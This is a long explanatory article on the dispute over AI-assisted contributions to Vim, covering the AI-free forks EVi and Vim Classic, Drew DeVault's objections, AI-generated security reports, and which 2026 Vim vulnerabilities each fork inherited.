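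The loudest argument concerned *Add setrepeat() and getrepeat() functions for dot command control* (2026), a proposal to let scripts control what Vim repeats when the user presses the full stop key. In March, people argued about it in a long thread on the social network Mastodon. One critic complained that the change's author was answering in long AI-written messages, and that the two sides were passing their chatbots' opinions to each other. Someone who had read the discussion defended Brabandt, who had used Claude to look for problems in the change, whereas the AI-written text came from the change's author.

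Vim's rule does not clearly cover AI-written reviews or AI-written replies to them. Brabandt had asked for disclosure of AI in contributions, but it is unclear whether a reply to a reviewer counts as a contribution. In September, Gordon asked SDL's contributors not to send AI-written replies, but a Vim maintainer may still end up reading an LLM's answer to points that another LLM raised.

Some people in the Mastodon thread wanted to leave Vim, but Neovim, the obvious alternative, also had commits credited to Claude. One wondered whether somebody would fork a version from before the AI-generated code. The rule's opponents could identify that code only because contributors had disclosed it under the rule.

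DeVault objected to the energy that AI uses, the mining behind its chips and the politics of the companies that sell it. Better tests or a stricter disclosure rule would not have won him over, because in his view the same objections apply to a flawless patch from Claude. Brabandt's rule deals with whether a change is good enough for Vim, which was never DeVault's complaint.

### Neovim's label and the trouble with counting

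According to LowEndBox's *Vim Fracturing Along LLM Lines*, Neovim explicitly allows contributions from LLMs, as Vim does. Neovim's maintainers put an "AI assisted" label on these pull requests. Rudra wrote in June that there were a fair number of them and that many had been merged, but did not give a figure. Anyone can search GitHub for the label to see which ones the maintainers merged, though this would miss pull requests from contributors who did not disclose using AI.

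Vim has no such label, so the obvious method is to search its history for "Co-Authored-By" lines that name an AI. One copy of the log has 23,558 commits, and according to Debian (2026), the current 9.2 series had reached patch 1,421 by 2 December. Seven of the GTK4 repairs made between May and August give a rough idea of the result, as four of them credit Claude. All seven fix code that Claude had helped to write, so the share for Vim as a whole is probably lower.

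The search for co-authors would miss some disclosed cases. Vim's *Commit Graph* (2026) shows two adjacent security fixes from early May. One lists Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author, while the other has only the note "Supported by AI". The search would also miss every patch in which Copilot or Claude found a problem during review and a person fixed it, unless that person mentioned the AI's role.

The total would also be hard to interpret. Brabandt merged the GTK4 interface as a single patch, so its thousands of lines count as one patch, the same as a two-line fix. A credit to Claude does not show whether Claude wrote all the code, only a test or only the commit message.

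## EVi and Vim Classic, the two forks

EVi and Vim Classic are both based on versions of Vim from before anyone was using AI to write its code, as far as their developers know. EVi's developers started from Vim 9.1.0, released in January 2024, and Drew DeVault started Vim Classic from version 8.2.0148, which is about four years older. They left out everything Vim's maintainers merged afterwards, including code people had written by hand, rather than taking the current version and removing only the patches that credit Claude or another model.

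Removing patches one at a time is hard because programmers write each patch to fit the code as it is at the time. Suppose Claude rewrites a function in March and a volunteer corrects a mistake in it by hand in May. If the forks' developers remove the March patch, the May patch no longer fits, and they have to work out whether the older function had the same mistake. They would face this problem repeatedly. They also couldn't remove AI-generated code that contributors hadn't disclosed.

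An old starting point avoids both problems, but the forks lose good work along with the code their developers object to.

### EVi

In March 2026 the user todsacerdoti posted *EVi, a Hard-Fork of Vim* on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. EVi's developers had written that they wanted to build on Vim "while avoiding AI taint", and several readers asked what the taint was. One searched Vim's tracker for recent arguments about AI and found none, but then found a commit listing Claude as co-author. Another had seen a number of commits with a note that Claude had supported the work.

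One reader wanted EVi's developers to point out the offending parts of Vim. Another replied that no particular part was at fault, because some people object to any contribution from an LLM. EVi's developers therefore had no reason to inspect the patches and keep the good ones.

Early reports gave EVi's fork point as Vim 9.1.2073, from January 2026. EVi (2026), the project's website, now gives it as 9.1.0, which it describes as coming "before AI was used in the project". The developers probably moved the fork point for that reason. Brabandt had added his disclosure rule on 31 December 2025, only days or weeks before 9.1.2073. Contributors could have been using AI for months by then without being asked to disclose it, and a search of the commit messages would not find that code.

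The move left EVi without 2,073 numbered patches, or two years of work on Vim, most of it probably done without AI. EVi still has everything Moolenaar merged, because version 9.1.0 came out five months after his death. It also has Vim9 script, Vim's newer scripting language, so most plugins written in it by early 2024 should still work. Plugins that use functions added since then may not.

EVi's developers can't be certain that 9.1.0 is free of AI-generated code. When that version was released, ChatGPT had been available for more than a year, and Copilot for longer. A contributor could have pasted in a few lines from either, although the models of that time were much less useful than today's in a codebase as large and old as Vim's.

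Their rule for new contributions is stricter than SDL's. LowEndBox reported that anyone who tries to submit an AI-written patch or pull request is permanently banned and cannot appeal. Gordon only refuses the change, so an SDL contributor who hadn't read the rule can apologise and send a handwritten one. In EVi, a newcomer who mentions that Claude helped him could lose the right to contribute for good, while someone who hid it would probably not be caught. A ban based on a mistaken accusation would also be permanent, and people on Vim's tracker have already accused a contributor on suspicion alone.

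EVi began under the Codeberg account NerdNextDoor. In a notice dated 4 September, its developers wrote that only four people work on it, in some of their free time, and that none of them had ever contributed to Vim. They were learning the code as they fixed bugs in it. They had not expected EVi to be so popular and were struggling to keep up with bug reports and feature requests. They asked for more help or, failing that, a global campaign for a four-day working week.

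EVi's developers have still made it fairly easy to install. They offer it for Arch Linux, Debian, Ubuntu, Guix, Nix and macOS, and volunteers maintain packages for Gentoo, OpenBSD and openSUSE. The package for Fedora and related distributions is unfinished. The developers describe all of these packages as "still testing" and do not present EVi as a finished replacement for Vim.

### Vim Classic

DeVault is a programmer who founded SourceHut, a site that hosts open source projects, and started Sway, a window manager for Linux desktops. He has used Vim for almost everything he has written, and has "hjkl", the keys that move its cursor, tattooed on his wrist. In his announcement of 25 March, DeVault wrote that he was mourning Vim as he had mourned Moolenaar, whom he never met. He declined to guess what Moolenaar would have thought of generative AI and did not accuse the current maintainers of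 betraying him.

DeVault first considered starting from Vim 9.0, the last major version released in Moolenaar's lifetime. It came out in June 2022, months before ChatGPT, so concern about AI-generated code would hardly have ruled it out. He instead chose 8.2.0148, from January 2020, because the next patch introduced Vim9 script. That language was still young when Moolenaar died, and his successors had done much of the work on it since. DeVault wrote that he had neither the time nor the energy to go through that work and decide what to keep.

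So DeVault chose his fork point mainly to limit the work. It also gives him a stronger claim than EVi's developers have that his starting code is free of AI output, since neither ChatGPT nor Copilot existed in January 2020. But the fork, made partly in Moolenaar's memory, leaves out the last three and a half years of his work, although DeVault wrote that he wanted to honour the effort Moolenaar had put into Vim9 script.

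#### Plugins

A Vim plugin is a set of scripts that the editor reads and runs. A script in the newer language normally begins with the command `vim9script`, which Vim Classic does not recognise, so the plugin fails immediately. Plugins in the older language generally work, but some call functions that Vim gained after January 2020.

DeVault's settings needed very few changes, and all his plugins worked except fzf.vim, which finds files from fragments of their names. Many people would miss it. Yokota, for example, kept it in the deliberately small set of plugins described in *plain Vim setup* (2026). DeVault asked for help, and a reader known as dzwdz found the cause.

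Yokota also uses a Vim 9 feature that comments and uncomments lines of code with a couple of keystrokes. Someone who moved to Vim Classic would have to find an older plugin that does the same job. This is a small loss, but users of an editor from 2020 will meet many like it, and which ones matter depends on their habits.

Vim also needs regular updates to the files that control how it colours each programming language. If a language gains a keyword, Vim displays it as ordinary text until somebody updates the file. DeVault asked particularly for help with these files. The work suits newcomers because it requires knowledge of the language but not of Vim's C code.

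#### Changes from Vim

By the time DeVault announced the fork, he had backported a handful of patches from Vim. Most dealt with publicly catalogued security flaws (CVEs), and a few fixed minor bugs. He had also written some patches so the old code would compile with current tools.

He plans to keep maintenance "slow and quiet". He will gladly take new bug fixes, and perhaps a few features if someone makes a good case for them. He will consider small patches from Vim but examine them more closely than other changes. He didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a patch from 2026 may contain AI-generated code.

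DeVault relies on Vim's contributors to keep disclosing their use of AI so that he can tell which patches to avoid. One programmer on Hacker News responded to the arguments about EVi by advising people to use whatever tools they like and leave Claude out of the commit message, saying it was nobody else's business. If Vim's contributors followed that advice, DeVault would have to refuse all recent patches or accept some AI-generated code without knowing it.

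#### Version 8.3.0

DeVault released Vim Classic 8.3.0 at the start of June. Moolenaar had gone straight from 8.2 to 9.0, so 8.3 was unused. Linuxiac's *Vim Classic 8.3 Debuts as an AI-Free Vim Fork* reports that the project calls the release an alternate history in which Vim 8.3 came out without Vim9 script.

In the announcement, the developers called the release stable and promised long-term support, but warned that they had not reviewed every patch merged into Vim since 8.2.0148, so bugs already fixed in Vim may remain in Vim Classic. They had looked harder for security fixes but did not guarantee they had found them all. They recommended the release to early adopters, which Rudra, writing for It's FOSS, took to mean that people should not yet rely on it for daily work.

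"Stable" makes sense here if it means that the editor will change little, not that DeVault has dealt with all the known faults. That suits a user who mostly wants the same keys to do the same things in ten years. Someone who edits files from strangers has more reason to worry about the missing fixes.

The release came only as source code, signed with DeVault's cryptographic key, so users had to compile it themselves or wait for a package. DeVault also kept Moolenaar's custom of asking users to donate to children in Uganda. The charity ICCF Holland dissolved after Moolenaar's death, so Vim Classic directs users to Kuwasha, which continues its work.

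### DeVault's case against AI

In his announcement, DeVault objected to somebody using AI to write a Battleship game for Vim, but most of his reasons for the fork have little to do with text editors. He blamed generative AI for raising energy prices in poor communities, disrupting wildlife and fresh water, and increasing pollution. He wrote that the demand for chips worsens the dangerous conditions for African cobalt miners. He also accused the industry of spreading fascist propaganda, paying for fascist politics, and inflating a financial bubble that will ruin millions of poor people when it bursts.

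DeVault made a longer case for the fork to Jason Polak, a wildlife photographer and former programmer, in *Drew DeVault on an AI-free version of Vim*. Polak asked whether the fork was practical or philosophical. DeVault said it was both, and also an ethical and political necessity.

Two of DeVault's practical reasons resemble those of Gordon and other maintainers: projects that allow AI get careless pull requests, and maintainers cannot establish where an LLM's code came from. His third is that people who rely on LLMs lose their own skills, which he called established without citing a study. He may be right about programmers who stop reading what they submit, but it is harder to see what an expert loses by using Claude for a routine repair and checking it.

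He also believes that AI damages programming as a craft. He thinks the hard part is knowing what code to write, which takes careful thought about the problem, and that writing it is comparatively easy. He complained that programmers had looked for shortcuts long before LLMs and that AI lets them produce bad software much faster. But if deciding what to write is the hard part, a programmer who has already done that thinking arguably loses little by letting a model write the code. DeVault would presumably reply that programmers who no longer have to write code themselves soon stop thinking carefully about the problem.

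On ethics, he told Polak that poor people who live near data centres cannot afford the rise in electricity prices, and that cheap phones are disappearing because AI companies buy up the components. He also said that AI tools inform decisions about whom to kill in war, and that Claude was "allegedly involved" in the February bombing of an Iranian school that killed 120 children. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

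DeVault has compared people who use or excuse AI to "good Germans", meaning those who went along with the Nazis, and he told Polak that the comparison had led one reader to give up AI. Other programmers find his tone tiresome, including some who agree that AI has serious drawbacks.

A more practical objection is that forking a text editor does almost nothing about these harms. Vim is free, so its users pay AI companies nothing, and the electricity behind its AI-assisted patches must be a tiny part of what data centres consume. Part of DeVault's answer is that he wanted to keep his own conscience clear. He also thinks that programmers who use AI make it respectable, so refusing publicly has some effect. He admitted to Polak that he often feels lonely and powerless, but he hopes that many small refusals will add up. That depends on how other people respond, and so far the response to Vim Classic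 has been modest.

### Do data centres use 1.5 per cent of the world's energy?

DeVault gave only one figure for the environmental damage, writing that the AI boom is driving data centres to consume "a full 1.5% of the world's total energy production". The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) also gives a figure of about 1.5 per cent, but of the world's electricity, which is only part of the energy people use. It estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024.

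DeVault's figure would be right for electricity, but he wrote "energy", for which it is about five times too high. Electricity makes up roughly a fifth of the energy that reaches final users, since most cars run on petrol, many homes burn gas for heating and steelworks burn coal. Data centres therefore use about 0.3 per cent of that energy.

The estimate also covers every kind of data centre, including those that handle films, email and bank payments. Data centres used a lot of electricity before ChatGPT existed, so the AI boom can account for only some of the 1.5 per cent. DeVault did not quite say that AI uses all of it, but a reader could easily get that impression.

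He has a better case on the trend. The agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than twice the 2024 figure and nearly 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It named AI as the most important cause of the growth. A figure for 2024 therefore probably understates what data centres use now.

Data centres' share of the world's electricity also reveals little about the people DeVault worries about most. Companies build data centres close together in certain regions, where they can strain the local grid even if their worldwide share is small. Testing his claim about poor neighbours would require electricity bills from those places. The mistake over energy weakens his most quotable sentence but leaves most of his environmental argument intact.

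### Who uses the forks

The best sign that people use EVi is its developers' complaint that they cannot keep up with requests. For Vim Classic, the clearest sign is a package for FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. FreshPorts' *vim-classic* (2026) dates the package to 13 August. It contained version 8.3.0 and still did two days later, so DeVault had probably not released a newer version in the ten weeks since June.

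The person who added Vim Classic to FreeBSD did not mention AI. In the note in *editors/vim-classic*, they wrote only that they and some others prefer a more streamlined Vim. Because DeVault left out Vim9 script, the editor appeals to people who may not care whether its developers use AI.

In *Vim alternatives on OpenBSD*, the blogger jcarnat (2026) describes looking for a replacement in November for both reasons. He had used editors of this family for many years. He already disliked Vim's size, with a 4.7-megabyte program file and another 7.1 megabytes of supporting files, and hated that it responds to the mouse by default. When Vim's maintainers began to accept AI-generated code, he decided he had had enough.

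He chose his candidates with the help of a public list of AI-free software on Codeberg, so he did not consider Neovim. He ended up with eight, including EVi and Vim Classic. The others were smaller editors that also descend from or imitate vi, the 1970s program that Vim was modelled on.

His requirements were modest. He writes emails in French and English, edits scripts and configuration files, and reads code in several languages. He insisted on vi's usual commands, coloured syntax, accented characters and ordinary search patterns. He also wanted split windows and spell checking, but could do without them. His favourite Vim feature is the side-by-side comparison of two files, which he uses when an upgrade changes his configuration.

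The simplest candidates had basic shortcomings. OpenBSD's own vi could not display accented characters properly and had no syntax highlighting, although he liked it and used it often. A version called Nvi handled accents but also lacked highlighting. Neatvi was supposed to offer both, but he had to compile it himself and soon lost interest because of how it treated accented characters by default.

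Vim had all the features on his list long before 2020, so both forks inherited them, and a user like him would lose little by going back to either version. But they also inherited the mouse setting, which dates from 2016, so neither fork would automatically please someone who was annoyed with Vim before AI became an issue.

Other people will miss more. On Slashdot, a technology news site, readers of *Vim Classic 8.3 Launched as an AI-Free Vim Fork* objected that DeVault had gone back about six and a half years. One mocked his handwritten "artisan" code because a compiler turns it into machine code anyway. Another explained that a compiler translates a programmer's code according to fixed rules, so the programmer still decides what the program does, whereas a programmer who asks an LLM to fix a crash leaves much of that decision to the LLM.

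### Who will do the work

When EVi appeared, one programmer wrote on Hacker News that "a fork is a lot of work." He thought that pressing GitHub's fork button and writing a blog post did not count, and he wanted to hear how the project was doing in three months or a year. He doubted that EVi's developers could keep up with Vim even if they only filtered out the AI commits.

To keep up with Vim, the forks would have to review an average of more than four numbered patches a day. Vim 9.2 dates from 14 February, and jcarnat's OpenBSD package was already at 9.2.1178 on 3 November. If one of EVi's four developers spent fifteen minutes deciding whether the fork needed each patch, that would take over an hour a day, before any backporting. Many of the patches are trivial or concern features the forks don't have, but somebody has to look at them to find that out.

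Maintaining a fork takes experience as well as time. LWN reported that Vim lost a considerable amount of knowledge when Moolenaar died, even though people who had worked with him for years took over. EVi's developers started without that experience. They can read the code and its history, but a maintainer who remembers why Moolenaar wrote a strange-looking line is less likely to break something by tidying it.

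LowEndBox predicted that both forks would fade because few people write code for Vim and its relatives, only a small fraction of them are upset about AI, and that fraction is now divided between two projects. The article's author argued that the forks offer nothing except the absence of AI and that slower progress will hurt users. He also disliked the political flags on Vim Classic's website.

He is right that two small groups are duplicating work. Both have to fix the same old bugs, and a fix for EVi will often need changes before it works in Vim Classic, whose code is four years older. But the FreeBSD package shows that at least one person wanted Vim Classic for another reason, and slower progress is not a disadvantage for somebody who was already tired of new features.

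This criticism applies more to EVi than to Vim Classic. DeVault promised very little, and he can keep that promise with a few backports a month if other people help with the language files. EVi's four developers are still learning the code, but they want to build further on Vim and are trying to answer requests for new features. They need new contributors much more than DeVault does, and their threat of a permanent ban may put off a few nervous ones.

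Three months after the sceptic's comment, DeVault had released a version of Vim Classic and EVi was still going. By September, EVi's developers had packages for many systems and too much to do. LWN's *Forking Vim to avoid LLM-generated code*, written when both projects were new, said they were on track to become stable alternatives "as long as enough people are interested". Plenty of people seem interested in using the forks, but too few will fix them.

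### Human Emacs

Users of Emacs, Vim's oldest rival, are trying to settle whether to accept AI-generated code before any gets into their editor. Emacs is part of GNU, a project that has developed free software since the 1980s. In March 2026, the Emacs maintainers were refusing AI-generated code as a precaution until GNU decided on a policy for all its programs.

Human Emacs (2026) is a declaration by users who fear that GNU will allow LLM contributions to Emacs. They intend to keep using and developing a version without them, by supporting GNU Emacs if GNU bans such contributions and forking it if GNU allows them. They are reluctant to fork because earlier forks of Emacs caused bitter arguments and did not always succeed. They name Vim, Linux and the file-copying tool rsync as projects that have let their users down, and Vim Classic as an example of a fork that resulted.

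The signatories mainly object that the Emacs maintainers have worried almost entirely about copyright. A lawyer might one day find a safe way to accept an LLM's code, which would leave the maintainers no reason to refuse it. The signatories want a ban based on the harm AI does, including harm to trust between people who work on a project. Like Gordon's September text, such a ban would not depend on the law.

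They also refuse to discuss whether LLMs are any good at programming, which they consider irrelevant. They won't discuss models that anyone can download and run at home either, because companies still train them on material taken from the web without permission. They would reconsider if users could train a model entirely themselves on data that people had agreed to share, but they regard that as science fiction for now.

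They also do not want to argue about contributors who hide their use of AI. They write that people could always lie about where a patch came from, and that a project can treat undisclosed AI-generated code like any other plagiarism. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say a ban is useless unless it can be enforced perfectly. It is less reassuring for users who want a guarantee that no line of their editor was generated by AI, but no maintainer can give that guarantee.

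The declaration disputes an Emacs maintainer's claim that such decisions belong to GNU as a whole and not to a single program. It argues that nothing prevents the maintainers from adding a stricter rule of their own, so they could make the temporary ban permanent even if GNU allowed AI. If the maintainers agreed, nobody would need a fork.

At least a hundred people have signed the declaration, compared with the four who work on EVi, but signing takes a minute and does not assign anyone a job. The organisers have set up a mailing list and a chat channel, but they may not find out how many signatories are willing to maintain an editor unless GNU decides against them.

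The signatories would have a large advantage over EVi and Vim Classic because they could start with a current editor, without giving up years of other people's handwritten work. The Emacs maintainers are refusing AI-generated code while they wait, so the signatories could copy Emacs as it stood the day before the rule changed.

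## Bug reports from AI and security repairs in the forks

LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026) includes a 9 April article about open source maintainers who were getting more real security reports from AI than they could easily handle. Two days after the article appeared, Gordon complained in SDL's policy that AI often reports bugs that don't exist. Both accounts are believable, because the models had improved within a few months and a maintainer's opinion depended on which reports he had seen.

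Real flaws cause more trouble for the Vim forks than false reports do. Whenever somebody finds a flaw in Vim, the developers of EVi and Vim Classic have to check whether their older code has it too. If it does, they need a fix, and the one in Vim may be AI-generated.

### False reports at curl, then real ones

curl is a widely used program for transferring data over networks. In April 2019 its developers began paying people who reported security flaws. They confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000, according to Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. In the earlier years, more than 15 per cent of the submissions described a real flaw. From 2025 the share was below 5 per cent, so the developers had to read more than twenty reports for each flaw they confirmed.

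Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, blamed a flood of careless AI-generated reports, though he added that reports without obvious signs of AI had also got worse. While curl paid for reports, somebody who knew nothing about it could paste in an LLM's answer and hope for a reward, and a developer had to work out why it was wrong. On 26 January 2026 Stenberg announced that the payments would end, and they stopped on 31 January. People can still report flaws, but they no longer have a financial reason to invent them.

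Stenberg also complained about false reports in a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open source developers. Two months later, according to LWN, he was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports that he considered "really good". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, noticed the change too. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Before that, Kroah-Hartman recalled, the kernel's developers had found the false reports rather funny.

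Better models probably explain most of the improvement in curl's bug reports, because the kernel's maintainers saw the same improvement and their security team had to recruit more people to handle the useful reports. Ending the bounty may also have helped curl by driving away people who wanted easy money.

LWN also reported that new CVEs across all software reached a monthly record of 6,243 in March. The kernel had 64 in January, 191 in February and 171 in March. These figures are weaker evidence than the maintainers' accounts because they include flaws that people found without AI, and because the kernel's count fell slightly in March despite the overall record.

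Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the newer models need little help. He had Claude look at a program's files one at a time and report the most serious flaw it could find. His team had more than 500 kernel crashes that an attacker might be able to exploit, but people still had to check each one because the model sometimes made things up. Anthropic benefits when people believe Claude is good at finding flaws. But Stenberg and Kroah-Hartman probably had no such interest, and Stenberg had recently been complaining about AI reports.

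Maintainers still received bad reports. On 20 November, Chiang described a flood of low-quality submissions, and GitHub had spent much of the year giving maintainers ways to limit them. Even a good model can produce a false report, and a careless person may send it without checking. But anyone who assumed in late 2026 that an AI-assisted security report was probably false was relying on curl's experience in 2025.

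Reports also take time to check when nobody knows whether AI was involved. In April, an online article claimed that Vim's maintainers had fixed one memory error but left 14 similar ones. Someone reported the problem both publicly and in a private security report. In *Incomplete fix for CVE-2026-28421* (2026), Matsumoto went through each place the article called exploitable and asked others to correct him if he was wrong.

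### The flaw Calif found in Vim

In late March, researchers at the security firm Calif told Claude to find a flaw in Vim. They wrote, "Somebody told me there is an RCE 0-day when you open a file", but did not say which part of Vim to look at. An RCE 0-day is a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's computer and that the program's maintainers do not know about.

A request like this can easily lead to a false answer because it assumes that the flaw exists. But Calif's researchers did not have to trust Claude's answer, because they had a file that demonstrated the flaw when opened. Gordon had asked for this kind of independent confirmation in April.

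The flaw involved modelines, which are lines in a text file that change Vim's settings for that file, such as the width of a tab. Because an attacker can write a modeline, Vim restricts what modelines can do. Brabandt (2026), in *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272*, explained that two protections were missing. One setting for the tab panel, which lists the open tabs, accepted small pieces of program code from a modeline that it should have refused. Vim ran that code under restrictions, but the function `autocmd_add()` did not check for them, so the code could escape them if the victim merely opened the file.

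Brabandt rated the flaw as high severity. It affected versions before 9.2.0272 that had the tab panel, which Vim includes by default. *Patch 9.2.0272* (2026) added the missing restriction to the setting, a short check to the function, and a test for each. Brabandt merged it on the morning of 30 March and announced it about 45 minutes later.

Brabandt thanked Koda Reef for identifying the flaw, explaining its cause and suggesting fixes. He mentioned neither Calif nor Claude and did not credit AI in the commit message, so the evidence for Claude's part comes from Calif. If Reef's suggestions came from Claude, some of the repair may have too, but nothing in Vim's history shows this.

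Calif then asked Claude a similar question about Emacs, and Claude again found a flaw that Calif could demonstrate. The Emacs maintainers declined to fix it because they blamed git, a program for tracking changes to code. They disagreed with Calif about who should fix the flaw, not whether it existed.

Gordon's September text for sdl2-compat would discourage a report like Calif's. That is unfortunate, because attackers can ask Claude the same question and will not follow SDL's policy.

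### Which flaws the forks inherited

Neither fork started with the flaw that Calif found. Debian's *CVE-2026-34714* traces it to patch 9.1.1391, which came well after EVi's starting version, 9.1.0, and years after Vim Classic's, 8.2.0148. If EVi's developers had stayed with 9.1.2073, the starting version given in early reports, they would have had to fix the flaw.

GCVE (2026), a public database of security flaws, lists every version of Vim before 9.2.0272 as vulnerable, so someone who compared only version numbers would wrongly conclude that both forks needed the repair. Debian's volunteers looked for the change that introduced the flaw and marked their older versions of Vim as safe.

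EVi's developers still have a reason to take the half of the repair that adds the missing check to `autocmd_add()`. Vim gained that function in 2022, so EVi has it but Vim Classic does not. Without the tab panel, the missing check does not produce the flaw Calif reported, but it is still a gap in Vim's restrictions, and adding the check takes a few lines.

The next day, Brabandt's *patch 9.2.0276* (2026) repaired a similar flaw. Three other settings lacked the same restriction, and another function lacked the same kind of check. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-34982*, version 9.0.1378 is vulnerable, and Debian repaired its copy of 9.1.1230. EVi's starting version falls between the two, so EVi almost certainly inherited this flaw.

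Vim Classic is harder to judge. Debian also lists 8.2.2434 as vulnerable, but that version is 2,286 patches newer than DeVault's starting point. He would have to check whether the settings and the function existed in his code and whether an attacker could combine them.

Some flaws are much older than either fork. TuxCare, which repairs outdated Linux software for paying customers, fixed two of Vim's 2026 flaws in version 7.4.629, released more than ten years ago (TuxCare's *[CLSA-2026:1774525825] vim* (2026)). One is in netrw, Vim's file browser, which can also open files on other computers. The other is in the code that recovers unsaved work after a crash.

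The table covers these four flaws and a newer one in how Vim decodes JSON, a common format for exchanging data. It describes the code each fork started with and does not show later repairs.

| Flaw | Part of Vim | Oldest version listed as affected | In EVi's starting code? | In Vim Classic's starting code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34714, from Calif | Tab panel | 9.1.1391 | No | No |
| CVE-2026-34982 | Three other settings | 8.2.2434 | Almost certainly | Needs checking |
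| CVE-2026-28417 | File browser | 7.4.629 | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| CVE-2026-28421 | Crash recovery | 7.4.629 | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| CVE-2026-73071 | JSON decoding | 9.2.0511 | No | No |

Forking from an older version of Vim also brings back flaws that Vim's maintainers fixed long ago. Debian lists about ninety from 2022 alone for version 8.2.2434. EVi's developers got those fixes with version 9.1.0, but DeVault has to find the ones that apply to his code and backport them.

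He can take many of the early repairs without worrying about AI, because Moolenaar wrote them. LWN found in April that almost half the patches in Vim Classic were backports of Moolenaar's work. The repairs from 2025 and 2026, which both forks need, are the difficult ones.

Sometimes a fork avoids a flaw only because it never had the protection that failed. Vim can jump to a function by using a tags file, which lists where a program's functions are defined. Patch 9.2.0405 stopped these files from sending Vim to addresses on other computers. In *Create a fallback compatibility option for patch 9.2.0405*, MiguelBarro (2026) objected that people used this feature to read code on GitHub, and proposed a setting to restore it.

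Debian's *vim* describes a way to bypass the new protection. Vim's maintainers fixed the bypass in 9.2.1352. The official range of affected versions starts at 9.2.0405, which excludes the forks. But unless the forks' developers have added the protection themselves, a tags file can send their users to another computer without a bypass.

### Backporting repairs made with AI

LWN suggested that EVi and Vim Classic could share the work of backporting "LLM-free fixes" for security problems. That works for a fix like Moolenaar's, but Vim's maintainers have also used AI to write security fixes. LWN mentioned one that made Vim handle combined Unicode characters safely, probably the fix for CVE-2026-28420. Debian lists Vim 8.2.2434 and 9.0.1378 as vulnerable to that flaw, so the forks may well need a fix that Vim's maintainers made with AI.

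A clearer example is patch 9.2.0435 of 3 May, which is marked "Supported by AI" in Vim's commit log. It repairs a flaw in `path`, the setting that lists where Vim looks for files. An attacker could put a command there, and Vim would run it when the user asked Vim to complete a file name. Debian lists both of its older versions as vulnerable to this flaw too.

A fork's developer could copy the patch, but that might add AI-generated code to an editor meant to have none. He could instead write the code himself from Brabandt's one-sentence description of the solution, which is to skip entries that contain commands and stop modelines from changing the setting. That is practical for a small repair. But when the repair only adds one flag to one line, rewriting it is a less convincing way to keep AI out, because anyone writing it by hand would produce the same text.

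He could also avoid part of the problem by restricting modelines. Vim's maintainers did this in 9.2.0350. According to their explanation, reproduced by Linux From Scratch, a project that teaches people to build their own Linux system, the new `modelinestrict` setting keeps modelines from changing `path`. The forks could turn modelines off by default, as Debian does with Vim, and their users can do so by adding `set nomodeline` to their settings. Files could then no longer set their own tab width, which some users would miss.

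EVi's developers permanently ban people who submit AI-generated patches, but that rule does not settle what they should do when the only existing repair came from Vim's maintainers and Claude. EVi's website has no list of security repairs or policy on backporting them, so users have to search the code or ask to find out whether EVi has the repair for `path`. LWN counted 86 commits to EVi in its first month, mostly to replace the name "Vim", along with a handful of bug fixes and backports.

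DeVault told Polak that maintainers cannot establish where an LLM's code came from, so he can hardly copy patch 9.2.0435. He has been more open than EVi's developers about the risk of missing security fixes, and warned in June that Vim Classic 8.3.0 might still lack some.

By late August, Debian's list of possible flaws in 8.2.2434 had grown to include 16 that Vim's maintainers had repaired in patches 9.2.0653 to 9.2.0847, almost certainly all after DeVault's release. They include writes past the end of a block of memory when Vim reads a malicious spelling file, and commands hidden in file names. Some probably affect features that Vim Classic lacks. But FreeBSD's package still contained 8.3.0 in mid-August, and that version could include the repairs only if DeVault had found the same flaws first.

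Debian's volunteers have trouble keeping up too. On 2 December they had 40 open security issues for Vim 9.0.1378, the version in their previous stable release. They had done better with 9.1.1230, the version in the current release. For example, Debian's *CVE-2026-73072* shows that they backported the repair for a flaw in how Vim loads spelling files. EVi's developers could start from such backports, which fit their code better than the original repairs in Vim 9.2. They would still have to find out whether AI had helped with the original repair.

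Ordinary bugs raise the same problem with less urgency. In *patch 9.2.0997* (2026), Higashi fixed how Vim responds to some messages from other programs and credited Claude Opus 5. A fork can leave a bug like that unfixed for years, and its users will mostly be annoyed. With a security flaw, the fork's developers must accept a repair they distrust, write their own, or leave users exposed.

### Did AI-generated code cause Vim's 2026 flaws?

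*Vim Classic 8.3 Released* (tempodox, 2026) opened a discussion of the fork on Hacker News in June. One reader wrote that he had noticed Vim's use of AI when a series of security holes, "(re-)introduced by uncritical merging of LLM code", received CVEs. The history of individual flaws mostly contradicts his account, which would mean that the forks avoid flaws by avoiding AI-generated code.

The faults in netrw and crash recovery cannot have come from an LLM, because they were already in Vim 7.4.629. Debian's lists give a rough idea of how old the other faults are. In August, its list for Vim 8.2.2434 contained 36 flaws with CVE numbers from 2026. That version dates from early 2021, before ChatGPT or Copilot was available.

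Debian's lists probably include too many flaws. They show the tags file flaw under 9.0.1378, although its official range of affected versions starts much later, so a listing does not prove that anyone found the flaw in the old code. But even if a third of the 36 flaws do not belong there, most of the 36 are still older than AI coding tools.

The number of CVEs is no better evidence against AI-generated code. Vim had far more CVEs in 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released. More flaws are found when more people look for them or have better tools, and Claude has made looking much easier.

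Some of the 2026 flaws are in newer code. The one Calif found dates from 2025, before Brabandt asked contributors to disclose AI use, so the history cannot show whether anyone used AI to write it. Debian dates CVE-2026-32249 to patch 9.1.0011, from January 2024. EVi does not have this flaw because it forked from Vim 11 patches earlier. Debian's *CVE-2026-73075* describes another flaw that none of Debian's older versions of Vim have, but this does not show whether a person or AI wrote the faulty code.

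The best candidate for an AI-generated flaw is in Vim's JSON decoding. Brabandt announced it in July in *Use-after-free in JSON Decoding* (2026) and rated its severity medium. Vim could read memory it had already released, a mistake much like the one that spoiled the button labels in Matsumoto's GTK4 code. By Vim 9.2.0511, in May, contributors were openly using Claude.

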